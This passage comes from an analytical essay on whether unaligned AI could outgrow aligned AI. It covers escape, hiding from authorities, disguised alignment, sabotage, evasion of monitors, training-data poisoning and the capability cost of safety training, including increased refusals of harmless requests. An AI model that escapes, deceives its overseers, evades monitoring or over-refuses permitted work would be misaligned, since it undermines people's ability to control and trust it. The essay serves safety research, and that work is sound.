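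Alice would still have to collect the money, and could not sue if Beta took the weights and refused to pay. Selling to a second buyer would bring in less, because that buyer would face more competitors. Beta would also try to control its copy of the model, so Beta's growth would add to the unaligned side only if the copy secretly helped Alice or escaped. And a payment is a one-off gain, which could shrink Alpha's lead from 10,000-fold to tenfold without raising Alice's growth rate.

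### Human skill and labour

Alice would have to spend its money on things that people make. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a discussion with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current population of AI systems. They include the workers who mine quartz, run chip factories, maintain power plants and repair cables.

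Many of these people know things that nobody has written down. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

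Aligned AI also depends on human workers, so this dependence handicaps unaligned AI only if it has more trouble getting their help. An unaligned AI that looks like an ordinary customer can rent computers at the ordinary price. Its dependence makes it fall behind only if people refuse to deal with it, charge it more, or force it to spend effort on its disguise. For now, a complete refusal to supply it with electricity, chips and repairs would be enough to stop it, and people would not have to defeat it in a battle.

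### No standing in law

A human entrepreneur can get help from strangers because courts enforce contracts and protect property. An AI generally can't own anything or sue anyone in its own name, and some American states have passed laws to keep it that way. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The law defines personhood as the rights and obligations of individuals or other legal persons, so an AI cannot claim the legal status of a company either.

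According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and five more states had bills pending that June. Ohio's bill is among the most specific. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

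Tony Rost's Regulatory Review article criticises these laws because none expires or provides for a scientific review. The legal handicap therefore lasts until legislators or courts remove it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, is challenging Utah's law, and some scholars favour legal rights for AI as a way to keep the peace.

Without legal standing, an unaligned AI needs people or companies to hold its assets. The holders can steal them all, and the AI cannot call the police. It has to make loyalty more profitable than theft or find a way to threaten the holders. If its partners take a tenth of its income every year, its growth rate falls by about a tenth. The risk of betrayal may also rise as the AI gets richer, because there is more to steal.

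But the laws do little against an AI that controls a company through a willing director. The director signs the contracts, owns the shares and follows the AI's advice, and nobody has to recognise the AI as a person. Legislators mostly had other dangers in mind. Oklahoma's sponsor, for example, wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. The lack of legal standing therefore makes it harder for an unaligned AI to grow but doesn't prevent it, and how much harder depends largely on how easily the AI can find reliable partners.

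### Hiding and suppression

Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself, and gather money, computing power and allies, and that these tasks interfere with each other. A large training run could give it away, but if it doesn't improve, it has no advantage over other AIs. Gathering resources also attracts attention and takes time away from self-improvement. The AI could alternate between the three tasks, but that would take longer than doing them openly with plenty of computing power, and other AI projects would advance in the meantime. Turchin describes such an AI as "just another AI startup with additional burdens", because it also has to conceal its owners and its goals.

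One reader replied that secret training runs are not difficult, since several small AI companies have revealed nothing about theirs. Turchin called this a good point but added that the data centres presumably know who their customers are. The AI companies are also legal businesses with known founders. They keep their methods secret, but an escaped AI would have to hide who was buying the computing power. If hiding kept it from growing for three months of every year, it would grow 25% more slowly, a bigger slowdown than the 20% alignment tax in the earlier examples.

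People can also make the AI's position worse on purpose. The strategy-stealing assumption has the aligned side copying whatever its rival does, but Christiano wrote at the end of his post that a large coalition of humans has another option, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". He also mentioned strategies that work better for larger groups, such as working mainly with others who share one's values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority and has far more partners to choose from.

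Suppose an unaligned AI grows at 60% a year until the authorities find it and seize 90% of what it owns. Each seizure undoes nearly four years of growth. If the authorities succeed once every 19 years on average, the AI's long-run growth rate falls to 48%, the same as that of an aligned side with a 20% alignment tax. If they succeed more often, the AI declines relative to the aligned side. At a growth rate of 600%, though, each seizure undoes less than five months of growth, and the authorities have to succeed about every two years to offset the same tax. The faster AI grows, the more often the authorities have to succeed, unless one operation can remove every copy of the AI and all of its resources.

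Suppressing a rival is easier with a large lead. Matching everything the rival owns takes 1% of the aligned side's resources at 100 to 1 and 10% at 10 to 1, so waiting makes suppression harder if the rival is catching up. The majority also has to recognise the unaligned AI and agree to act against it. Christiano thought that an agent with no scruples about how it gained resources could pull ahead unless the majority could "agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". In Xu and Shulman's story, Beta has a reason to break such an agreement, because it could gain hundreds of billions of dollars by dealing with Alice while everyone would share the danger.

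### Sabotage and superior skill

Comparing how much each side owns may be the wrong way to predict who wins. In a comment on Xu and Shulman, Donald Hobson objected that they treated resources as a definite quantity that an agent can increase only slowly, by reinvesting, and can protect from much weaker opponents. But one party can steal from another, sabotage its factories, or divert its money while the victim still appears to be in charge. Hobson gave the example of an AI that sends military commanders a message so persuasive that they aim their nuclear weapons where the AI wants and think it was their own idea. Whoever first builds self-copying nanotechnology might also dominate the world, and building it might require only insight and common laboratory equipment.

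The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and questioned why overcoming a gap of 100 to 1 or even 1,000,000 to 1 should require a very large alignment tax. He pointed out that within a single generation, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, each with a tiny force. He argued that three such conquerors from the same small part of the world were too many to be explained by luck.

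These cases show that the number of soldiers is a poor guide to who will win. But smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec and Inca populations, and most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were local people with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Afonso had no such help from disease, but he mostly captured ports rather than conquering whole empires. Cortés's victory suggests that a small force can win by recruiting people from the society it attacks, but an unaligned AI that did the same would still depend on human help.

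Alpha also has a superhuman strategist, because it still has its own copy of Alice. Kokotajlo answered that this copy might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. Alpha might be able to make it work properly by paying the alignment tax, but the tax could include a delay that proved fatal in a direct contest. Perhaps no amount of money would be enough, and in that case Kokotajlo expected Alice to win however many resources Alpha had. Even a loyal copy would have to obey legal and ethical limits that Alice could ignore, although Alpha could more easily get the government to bomb its opponent.

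Alice could also attack targets that have no equivalent on its own side. Kokotajlo suggested that it might raise Alpha's alignment tax by removing the most important safety researchers, or cause a global catastrophe that left both sides with similar resources. Such attacks could decide the contest long before either side's growth rate mattered. They are most plausible if Alice can outthink everyone defending against it, including other AIs. If Alpha has a loyal copy of about the same ability, Alice loses much of this advantage and Alpha's larger resources matter more. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will know how to align AI as capable as Alice by the time one escapes.

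### When machines replace the workers

The unaligned AI's dependence on people may not last. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. If Cotra is right, the unaligned AI's disadvantage could disappear before a modest difference in growth rates has had much effect.

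A later issue of Planned Obsolescence divides AI's move away from dependence on people into stages, according to how much output would fall if people stopped working. Cotra writes that it would still fall by 100% in every major sector, because tractors and harvesters don't farm on their own. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can barely keep producing without people. They reach "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output. Computer chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can add nothing to the computer's play.

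These stages give a rough estimate of when the declining side would change. Suppose everyone refuses to work for the unaligned AI, and that each side's growth rate is proportional to its productivity. Let h be the fraction of productivity that an AI loses without human help, τ the alignment tax, and g the growth rate of an AI with neither handicap. Then

g_u = (1 − h)g and g_a = (1 − τ)g

The unaligned AI declines as long as h is greater than τ, and gains ground once h is smaller. With a 20% tax, it starts to catch up when doing without people lowers its productivity by less than 20%. This is close to Cotra's threshold for fully automated AI research, at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She admits that this threshold is arbitrary. Past supremacy, the aligned side's tax may also grow if it keeps people in jobs where they only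 slow the machines down.

A temporary handicap early on can decide the final outcome. Suppose h falls steadily from 100% to zero over 20 years, g is 60% a year and the alignment tax stays at 20%. The aligned side's lead grows from 100 to 1 to about 4,600 to 1 by year 16, then shrinks. The unaligned AI catches up in year 88, compared with year 38 if there were no boycott. It would have to grow more than 10^20-fold by year 88, so shortages of matter and energy would very likely stop growth while the aligned side was still ahead.

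But the boycott could fail much sooner. Cotra points out in her conversation with Lee that an AI that needed only a thousand people, rather than a million, might find enough volunteers, or coerce enough people, to do without everyone else. Lee thinks sustaining an AI-run society would take far more than a thousand people. But he expects that an AI could in principle run one a decade or more before robots can do everything, by directing people through cameras and earpieces, if they were willing to obey.

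Even if automation removed its need for human workers, an unaligned AI would still have to buy or seize enough mines and automated equipment to support itself. The machines that replace workers will mostly belong to the companies that buy them, and those companies could keep them locked, guarded and under the control of other AIs. Aligned companies could also make it harder for an unaligned AI to support itself by delaying automation, but this would slow their own growth, and Cotra expects competition to push the AI industry to automate within a couple of years of it becoming possible.

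### An unaligned AI that passes for aligned

An AI can avoid most of these handicaps if people believe it is aligned. Turchin expects the strongest competitor of an escaped AI to be one that pretends to be loyal and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company, who also wants power. This AI would have the company's computers, lawyers and reputation from the start. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems already run factories and data centres, design robots, write most code and make most trades before anything bad happens. An unaligned AI in such a position could reach human infrastructure without escaping.

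An unaligned AI that pretends to be aligned would still bear much of the alignment tax. If safety training makes models less capable, it makes this AI less capable too, even though the training failed to give it the intended goals. The AI has to wait for the same human approvals as an aligned AI, turn down profitable frauds that its overseers would probably discover, and keep its deception consistent. It can avoid the tax only where nobody is checking. If that lets it avoid a quarter of a 20% tax, and it can keep everything it earns, it grows at 51% a year while the aligned side grows at 48%. If the aligned side starts with a 100 to 1 lead, that lead lasts about 154 years, compared with 38 years against a rival that bears none of the tax.

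Most of what a disguised unaligned AI earns belongs to its owners. If it doubles a company's profits, the company becomes richer, while the AI's secret holdings grow only by what it can divert. On paper, its success may therefore look like growth of the aligned side. Hobson's objection is strongest here, because an unaligned AI that operates a factory owned by people could take control of it in practice without buying it.

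If copies of one disguised model ran a fifth of the economy, turned against their owners and kept control of what they ran, the aligned side's 100 to 1 lead would fall to less than 4 to 1, even if unaligned AI had not been growing faster. But the copies would also lose the trust that gave them workers, suppliers and legal protection. If machines still depended on people, the factories the copies controlled might soon stop working. The copies would lose much less by giving up the disguise if the factories could run and repair themselves.

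## The case that neither side has a built-in growth advantage

An unaligned AI that passes for aligned works with the same computers, code and training methods as an aligned one. Each could in principle do whatever the other does to gain resources or build successors. If so, both grow at the same rate, and their shares change only when people hand power to an unaligned AI by mistake or take it back.

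*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares such a mistake to investing in a Ponzi scheme. Someone who invests half their money in one loses that half for good but keeps the rest, and under the strategy-stealing assumption, whoever took the money cannot then grow it faster than the investor grows what remains.

People may understand a strategy but be unable to carry it out. Someone who knows that the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of moves still cannot search that many. But people may not have to do the work themselves. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith separated labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard supplies the values, and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete people at almost every job, but thinks human values could still compete if AI worked on their behalf. Equal growth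 therefore requires aligned AI, rather than people, to be as capable as unaligned AI.

If people keep handing power to unaligned AI by mistake, the outcome depends on how often they do so and how many of the mistakes they find and undo.

### Two pools of labour

In 2026 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model, developed mainly by David Johnston, of the AI labour that goes into building more AI. "Cooperative" labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while "uncooperative" labour makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. The model classifies labour by task rather than by AI, so if an AI cheats on one task in twenty, 5% of its labour is uncooperative.

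Let q_u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, q_c the cooperative share, and q_h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The first step is to add up all the new uncooperative labour before anyone corrects it:

G = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u

The first two terms are leakage, the uncooperative AI that cooperative AI and humans produce by accident, for example when a model learns something unintended in training. EleutherAI estimates that cooperative AI and humans each lose 6.2% of their work this way. The last term is the new uncooperative labour that uncooperative AI produces. The relative propagation rate, k_uu, is how much new labour uncooperative AI produces for every unit that cooperative AI produces with the same resources. If k_uu is 1, neither has an advantage.

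Developers then correct part of this. The fixed fraction, O_fix, is the share of misbehaviour that they have both found and fixed. It applies equally to new leakage and to uncooperative labour that already exists, so what gets through is

F_u = (1 − O_fix) G

Correction wastes some of the labour it catches. A filter that blocks a bad output destroys the work, but retraining a model can turn its labour cooperative. If δ is the share destroyed, which EleutherAI puts at 70%, total new production is

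F = q_c + q_h + k_uu q_u − δ O_fix G

Finally, the uncooperative share moves towards the fraction of new production that the uncooperative pool captures:

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

Here γ measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. The prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per year, so faster AI progress leads to the same shares sooner. One unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7.

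EleutherAI starts the model with a 5% uncooperative share and five times as much human labour as AI labour. G is then about 0.42, of which 0.31 is human leakage and only 0.05 comes from uncooperative AI reproducing itself. Developers fix 28% of G, and the rest is about 5% of new production, so the uncooperative share hardly changes at first. As AI labour grows, leakage from AI replaces leakage from humans at the same rate, but human work no longer dilutes the uncooperative pool's reproduction, so the uncooperative share begins to rise.

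The fraction assumed to be fixed also changes. Humans and cooperative AI build monitors, audits and fixes, while uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid them. Larger and more complex systems also create blind spots, even when no AI is trying to hide. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. One reason is that uncooperative AI would try harder, since it may lose everything if people catch it once, whereas monitoring can still succeed after some misses.

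The evidence for these numbers is uneven. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in between 1.6% and 4.8% of production traffic, depending on the model, and Google DeepMind found sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI settled on a detected rate of 2.5% and assumed that developers see half of all misbehaviour, which gives the starting share of 5%. Its range for the proportion developers see runs from 30% to 90%, which would put the starting share anywhere from about 8% down to 3%. Nobody measured leakage directly. EleutherAI worked out the rate that would keep today's misbehaviour roughly steady, given how much of it developers fix.

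In Anthropic's published audits, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months, which gives a rough speed of repair. But a score may also fall because a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. EleutherAI also found that newer audits tend to detect more misbehaviour than earlier ones did in the same models, so the earlier audits probably missed some.

### Why the two pools propagate equally

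EleutherAI set k_uu to 1 partly because a new training pipeline inherits tools, data and conventions from the last one, so good and bad behaviour may both persist at roughly their current level. In the longer run, cooperative AI might copy any method that uncooperative AI used to shape its successors. Hendrycks expected selfish AIs to spread better, but EleutherAI treated this as an open question. Uncooperative AI could spread with few resources by poisoning training data that others had paid for, but it would also have to work in secret and with less human help. EleutherAI calls its reasons for choosing 1 weak, and they do not show that the true value is close to 1.

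Lo and Zhao start with selfish AI growing faster. If serving people reduces an AI's new copies by 10% in a normal cycle, a selfish AI makes about 1.11 copies for every one the helpful AI makes, or a k_uu of roughly 1.11. The gap remains even if the helpful AI makes society richer and better at maintaining data centres, because selfish systems benefit from that too. Repairs reserved for helpful systems can offset the gap. But with a 2% chance of a shared failure each cycle, even perfectly directed repairs stop favouring helpful AI once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them.

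Even when two sides can make the same moves, they may not get the same results. Wei Dai gives an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can gamble, wait or surrender. A player who gambles has a 60% chance of winning and otherwise causes a disaster. If A waits, B gets the same choice, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

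B would gamble, because gambling is worth 1.8 to B and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from gambling and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. B wins without risk only because A cares more about avoiding disaster. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, competition for the far future would mostly be over a fixed total, with a few exceptions. Wei Dai answered that a side willing to threaten destruction would still have an advantage that a more altruistic side could not copy.

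Competition can also waste resources without changing anyone's share. In another of Wei Dai's examples, two players each own half a galaxy and burn resources to claim a second one. Each ends up burning half of what it owns, and they split the new galaxy equally. Both finish with three-quarters of a galaxy, when they could have had a whole one each by splitting the new galaxy without burning anything.

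### Where the uncooperative share settles

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. At 25%, the equations give a fixed fraction of about 19%, down from 28% at the start, because a larger uncooperative share means more evasion and less labour for monitoring. Developers would see misbehaviour in only about 8.5% of AI labour.

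Any one of these changes would bring the final share just under 10%: AI leakage at half the estimated rate, uncooperative AI propagating about 30% less well than cooperative AI, developers doing about three times as much monitoring, or developers fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found. The initial uncooperative share and the rate of human leakage make no difference in the long run, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

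Stronger penalties may not help either. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, a penalty must be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that the AI gains more by faking good behaviour or evading control.

The result is very sensitive to the assumption of equal propagation. Johnston's companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, reports that raising k_uu by only 3–4% leads to a full takeover. If uncooperative AI did 40% of the work in the central case, it would capture about 39% of new production, so its share would slowly fall. With a k_uu of 1.04, it would capture just over 40%, and its share would keep growing. Nobody can currently measure k_uu nearly that precisely. Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, mainly because leakage and self-propagation are poorly understood.

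EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of values, and in 35% of them the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. This figure depends heavily on the ranges EleutherAI chose. It drew k_uu evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so about three-fifths of the range is above 1.04 and none of it is as low as the 0.7 that would rescue the central case. Nearly a fifth of the runs had AI leakage between 22% and 95%.

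Letting leakage and propagation vary over time lowered the share of safe runs to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the swings were. A period of unusually good behaviour does little to make the future safer, but a bad period can let the uncooperative pool grow too large to shrink again.

### How quickly the failing runs fail

In the central case, AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour. It passes 20% more than five years after AI labour matches human labour. These dates assume AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

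Most of the failing runs are faster. The median run that ends above 20% passes that level about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. The fastest quarter pass it within about five months, and the fastest tenth pass it at around the time the two are equal. The slowest quarter take more than three years. Another 12% of the high-risk runs never reach 20% and settle between 10% and 20%.

Change in the model is gradual, even when AI labour overtakes human labour, because EleutherAI keeps the rates constant. A sudden rise in leakage would cause a sudden failure. To represent the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a new model turns against its developers, EleutherAI raised leakage to 90%. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% then required a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring productivity and the speed of repair.

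Developers would usually get some warning. If they saw no more misbehaviour when AI labour matched human labour than they see today, the chance of a good outcome rose from 35% to 60%. If they saw more, it fell to 29%. But for every good run there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's, so developers could not be certain that development was safe even if they saw no increase in misbehaviour.

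### A reduced case

A simpler version, which is an illustration and not one of EleutherAI's forecasts, separates the effects of propagation, leakage and correction. Suppose there is no human labour, cooperative AI leaks 5% of its work, developers always fix 30% of misbehaviour, and correction destroys nothing. The uncooperative share stops changing when

q_u = 0.7 × (0.05 q_c + k_uu q_u)/(q_c + k_uu q_u)

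With equal propagation, it settles at about 10%. The table shows how this changes with different rates of propagation, leakage and correction.

| k_uu | 30% fixed | Nothing fixed | 60% fixed | 30% fixed, leakage halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 3% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 19% | 100% | 4% | 12% |

If developers fix nothing, the uncooperative pool eventually takes over even with equal propagation, because labour leaks into it and none comes back. But an uncooperative pool that propagates 30% better than its rival ends up smaller when developers fix 60% of misbehaviour than one that propagates 30% worse does when they fix only 30%. In this version, correction can matter more than a built-in advantage. Without leakage, if developers fixed 30% of misbehaviour, the uncooperative pool would die out unless k_uu exceeded 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

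The reduced case leaves out evasion, so its shares are less sensitive to k_uu than those in the full model. When a growing pool can also weaken the monitors, a small advantage has a much larger effect.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a similar balance with a simpler equation. If V is the effort people put into checking AI and D is the pressure that makes it drift away from what they want, alignment settles at V/(V + D). When V is three times D, alignment settles at 75%. If checking stops while the pressure continues, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. The cooperative share in the reduced case decays in the same way when propagation is equal and developers fix nothing. With EleutherAI's value for γ, it halves about every 11 doublings of AI labour, which takes a little under five years if AI labour doubles every five months.

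### From labour pools to rival powers

EleutherAI's model describes misbehaviour inside the industry that builds AI, where the uncooperative pool is small and developers own nearly all the systems. It does not cover fights between pools of similar size, in which uncooperative AI might attack cooperative AI or outgrow people's ability to correct it. It also assumes policy stays the same, although people might slow AI development if they saw misbehaviour rising.

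The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. Johnston thinks almost none of it is, but expects that to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative pool would end up at around 1.5% of AI labour.

Developers can correct a model they own by retraining it, but they cannot retrain a rival that controls its own servers. Suppose, in the reduced case with equal propagation, that developers still catch 30% of new leakage but cannot correct any AI that has already escaped. The aligned share then halves about every 16 doublings of AI labour, or roughly every seven years at five months per doubling, even though neither side has a built-in growth advantage.

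This calculation groups all unaligned AI together, but an AI that went wrong inside an aligned company might have no reason to help an existing rival and could compete with both sides. The rival would have leakage too, because it would need successors that shared its goals. EleutherAI assumes that mistakes never turn uncooperative AI into cooperative AI, but a rival's mistakes could still produce AI disloyal to the rival. If both sides lost labour to such third parties at the same rate, neither would decline relative to the other.

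The model therefore shows how accidents and weak correction can let unaligned AI gain on aligned AI without a better way of growing. It cannot test whether two separate powers would grow equally fast, because it assumes equal propagation from the start. It also leaves out most of the losses that control would cause. In the model, correction never hits cooperative work by mistake, and the only direct loss is the misbehaving labour it destroys. A safeguard that cut cooperative AI's production by 4% would in effect raise k_uu to about 1.04, enough to turn EleutherAI's central case into a takeover unless the safeguard also reduced leakage or improved correction.

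## What safety training costs in capability

Safety training is one safeguard whose cost researchers can measure directly. They test a model on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, train it to be safer, and test it again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

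A positive tax means the model got worse. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but counts any improvement as zero, so its tax is never negative.

### The choice of comparison model

A developer builds a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives the model language and knowledge. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests, and later stages may teach it to reason at length or to refuse harmful requests. Every stage changes the model's test scores, so the same safety training can appear to reduce, preserve or improve capability depending on which earlier version the model is compared with.

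A raw pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, and may respond to a question with more questions. Training it to be both helpful and cautious will probably raise its scores. If the model can already follow instructions, the "before" score includes that gain, so the measured change is mostly the loss in capability. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) started from a model that could already follow instructions.

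*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) starts with four finished models of 27 to 72 billion parameters and makes an unaligned copy of each by removing a single direction in the model's internal activity that refusals depend on. Comparing each model with its copy isolates the effect of refusing. The comparison would miss any damage safety training had done to a model's arithmetic, for example, because the copy would have the same damage.

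In a contest between aligned and unaligned AI, the relevant baseline for an aligned model is the best unaligned model a rival could build or steal with the same resources. The published studies use more convenient baselines.

### Early losses and bonuses

Anthropic then moved from the prompt that Askell and colleagues had tested to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports severe alignment taxes on small models but "alignment bonuses" at 13 and 52 billion parameters. After this training, the larger models did better on language tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. Models that had first trained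 on code also became better at programming.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), argues that spending more on alignment served OpenAI's customers better than building a larger model. Training the model to follow instructions lowered its scores on some language tests, but mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced the drop.

These are cases of a negative tax, but the baseline was a raw model that is hard to use. Anyone building an unaligned AI would also want it to follow instructions, and could train it to be helpful without training it to refuse. Anthropic's researchers found a tension between helpfulness training and refusal training. Both AIs would then gain capability from the helpfulness training, and only the aligned one would lose any to the refusal training.

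Lin and colleagues found that as the answers of OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, came closer to what people preferred, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. They treated this as forgetting. The best remedy they tried, and one of the simplest, was to average the model's weights from before and after alignment training. This gave up some of the alignment gain, but it kept more ability for a given gain than nearly all the alternatives.

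### Reasoning models

The largest losses occur in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three such models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the instruction-tuned model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal consist of a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and postgraduate science (GPQA), and counted how often they gave harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

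The main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on the three tests before safety training. Its average fell to 32.5% after DirectRefusal, a tax of 31 points, and to 56.3% after SafeChain, a tax of 7 points. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal, but only to 30.8% with SafeChain.

Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model before reasoning training, averaged 40.8% and gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. The average is 8 points lower than that after DirectRefusal and nearly 16 points higher after SafeChain. The gain comes from the reasoning training, which also made the model much more likely to answer harmful questions.

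A larger loss of capability did not always bring a larger gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another model, LIMO-32B, by 8 points, while the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model, which DeepSeek had trained, lost only 1 point from the same data, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar text does less damage.

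The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips. A commercial developer probably wouldn't add safety so crudely at the end. DeepSeek, for instance, describes training its R1 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in a final stage. The experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but weaker evidence about how much careful training reduces capability.

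### Methods that reduce the loss

Xie and colleagues tested the suspicion about familiar text with a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Before training, they had the model rewrite every safety example in its own words. They replaced rewrites that rambled or commented on the task with the original text. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the safety data shifted it from its usual way of writing.

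Rewording helped with all three datasets, but unevenly. It recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, over half of the loss from R1-ACT, and only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. The remaining tax was between 9 and 16 points. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that it could already identify them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training step instead of the data. In ordinary training, each step moves the model's weights in the direction that most improves its performance on the safety data. Part of that movement may damage other abilities. To find out which part, they regularly run a few hundred general examples through the model, half about helpfulness and half about truthfulness, and work out which directions affect those abilities. If g is the safety direction, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span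 the general directions, the weights move along

g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

The subtraction removes any movement that would change the two general abilities, at least for small steps. It does not protect abilities that the general examples leave out.

Two models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, went through two rounds of safety training on 10,000 examples. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, projection recovered 60% of the performance Llama lost and nearly all of what Qwen lost. But Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 70.6% with projection, compared with 72.1% without it. Llama was also somewhat less safe with projection, scoring 94.5% on a test of harmful requests instead of the 99.9% it scored with ordinary training. In a timing test, one round of training took about 60% longer with projection.

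SAVeR² combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning. Another AI grades the model's responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning considers safety, the response avoids harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and any refusal includes useful advice. The model is trained on mathematics, programming and other subjects at the same time, and the method removes the part of any safety update that would make the model worse at them.

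| Study | Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, four tests, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| | s1.1-7B, four tests, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| | s1.1-7B, four tests, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
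| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, five tests | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 7B, five tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 14B, five tests | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

For SAVeR², "ordinary" means reinforcement learning with a single safety score. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Two of the SAVeR² models scored higher after training than before, but the extra practice in mathematics and programming may explain this. A fair test would compare them with models that had the same practice and no safety training. Some losses are also hidden in the averages. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. It also refused more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rising from about 5% before training to 48% afterwards, or 22% when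 the researchers added harmless examples to the training. Ordinary capability tests contain few such requests, so they largely fail to detect this increase.

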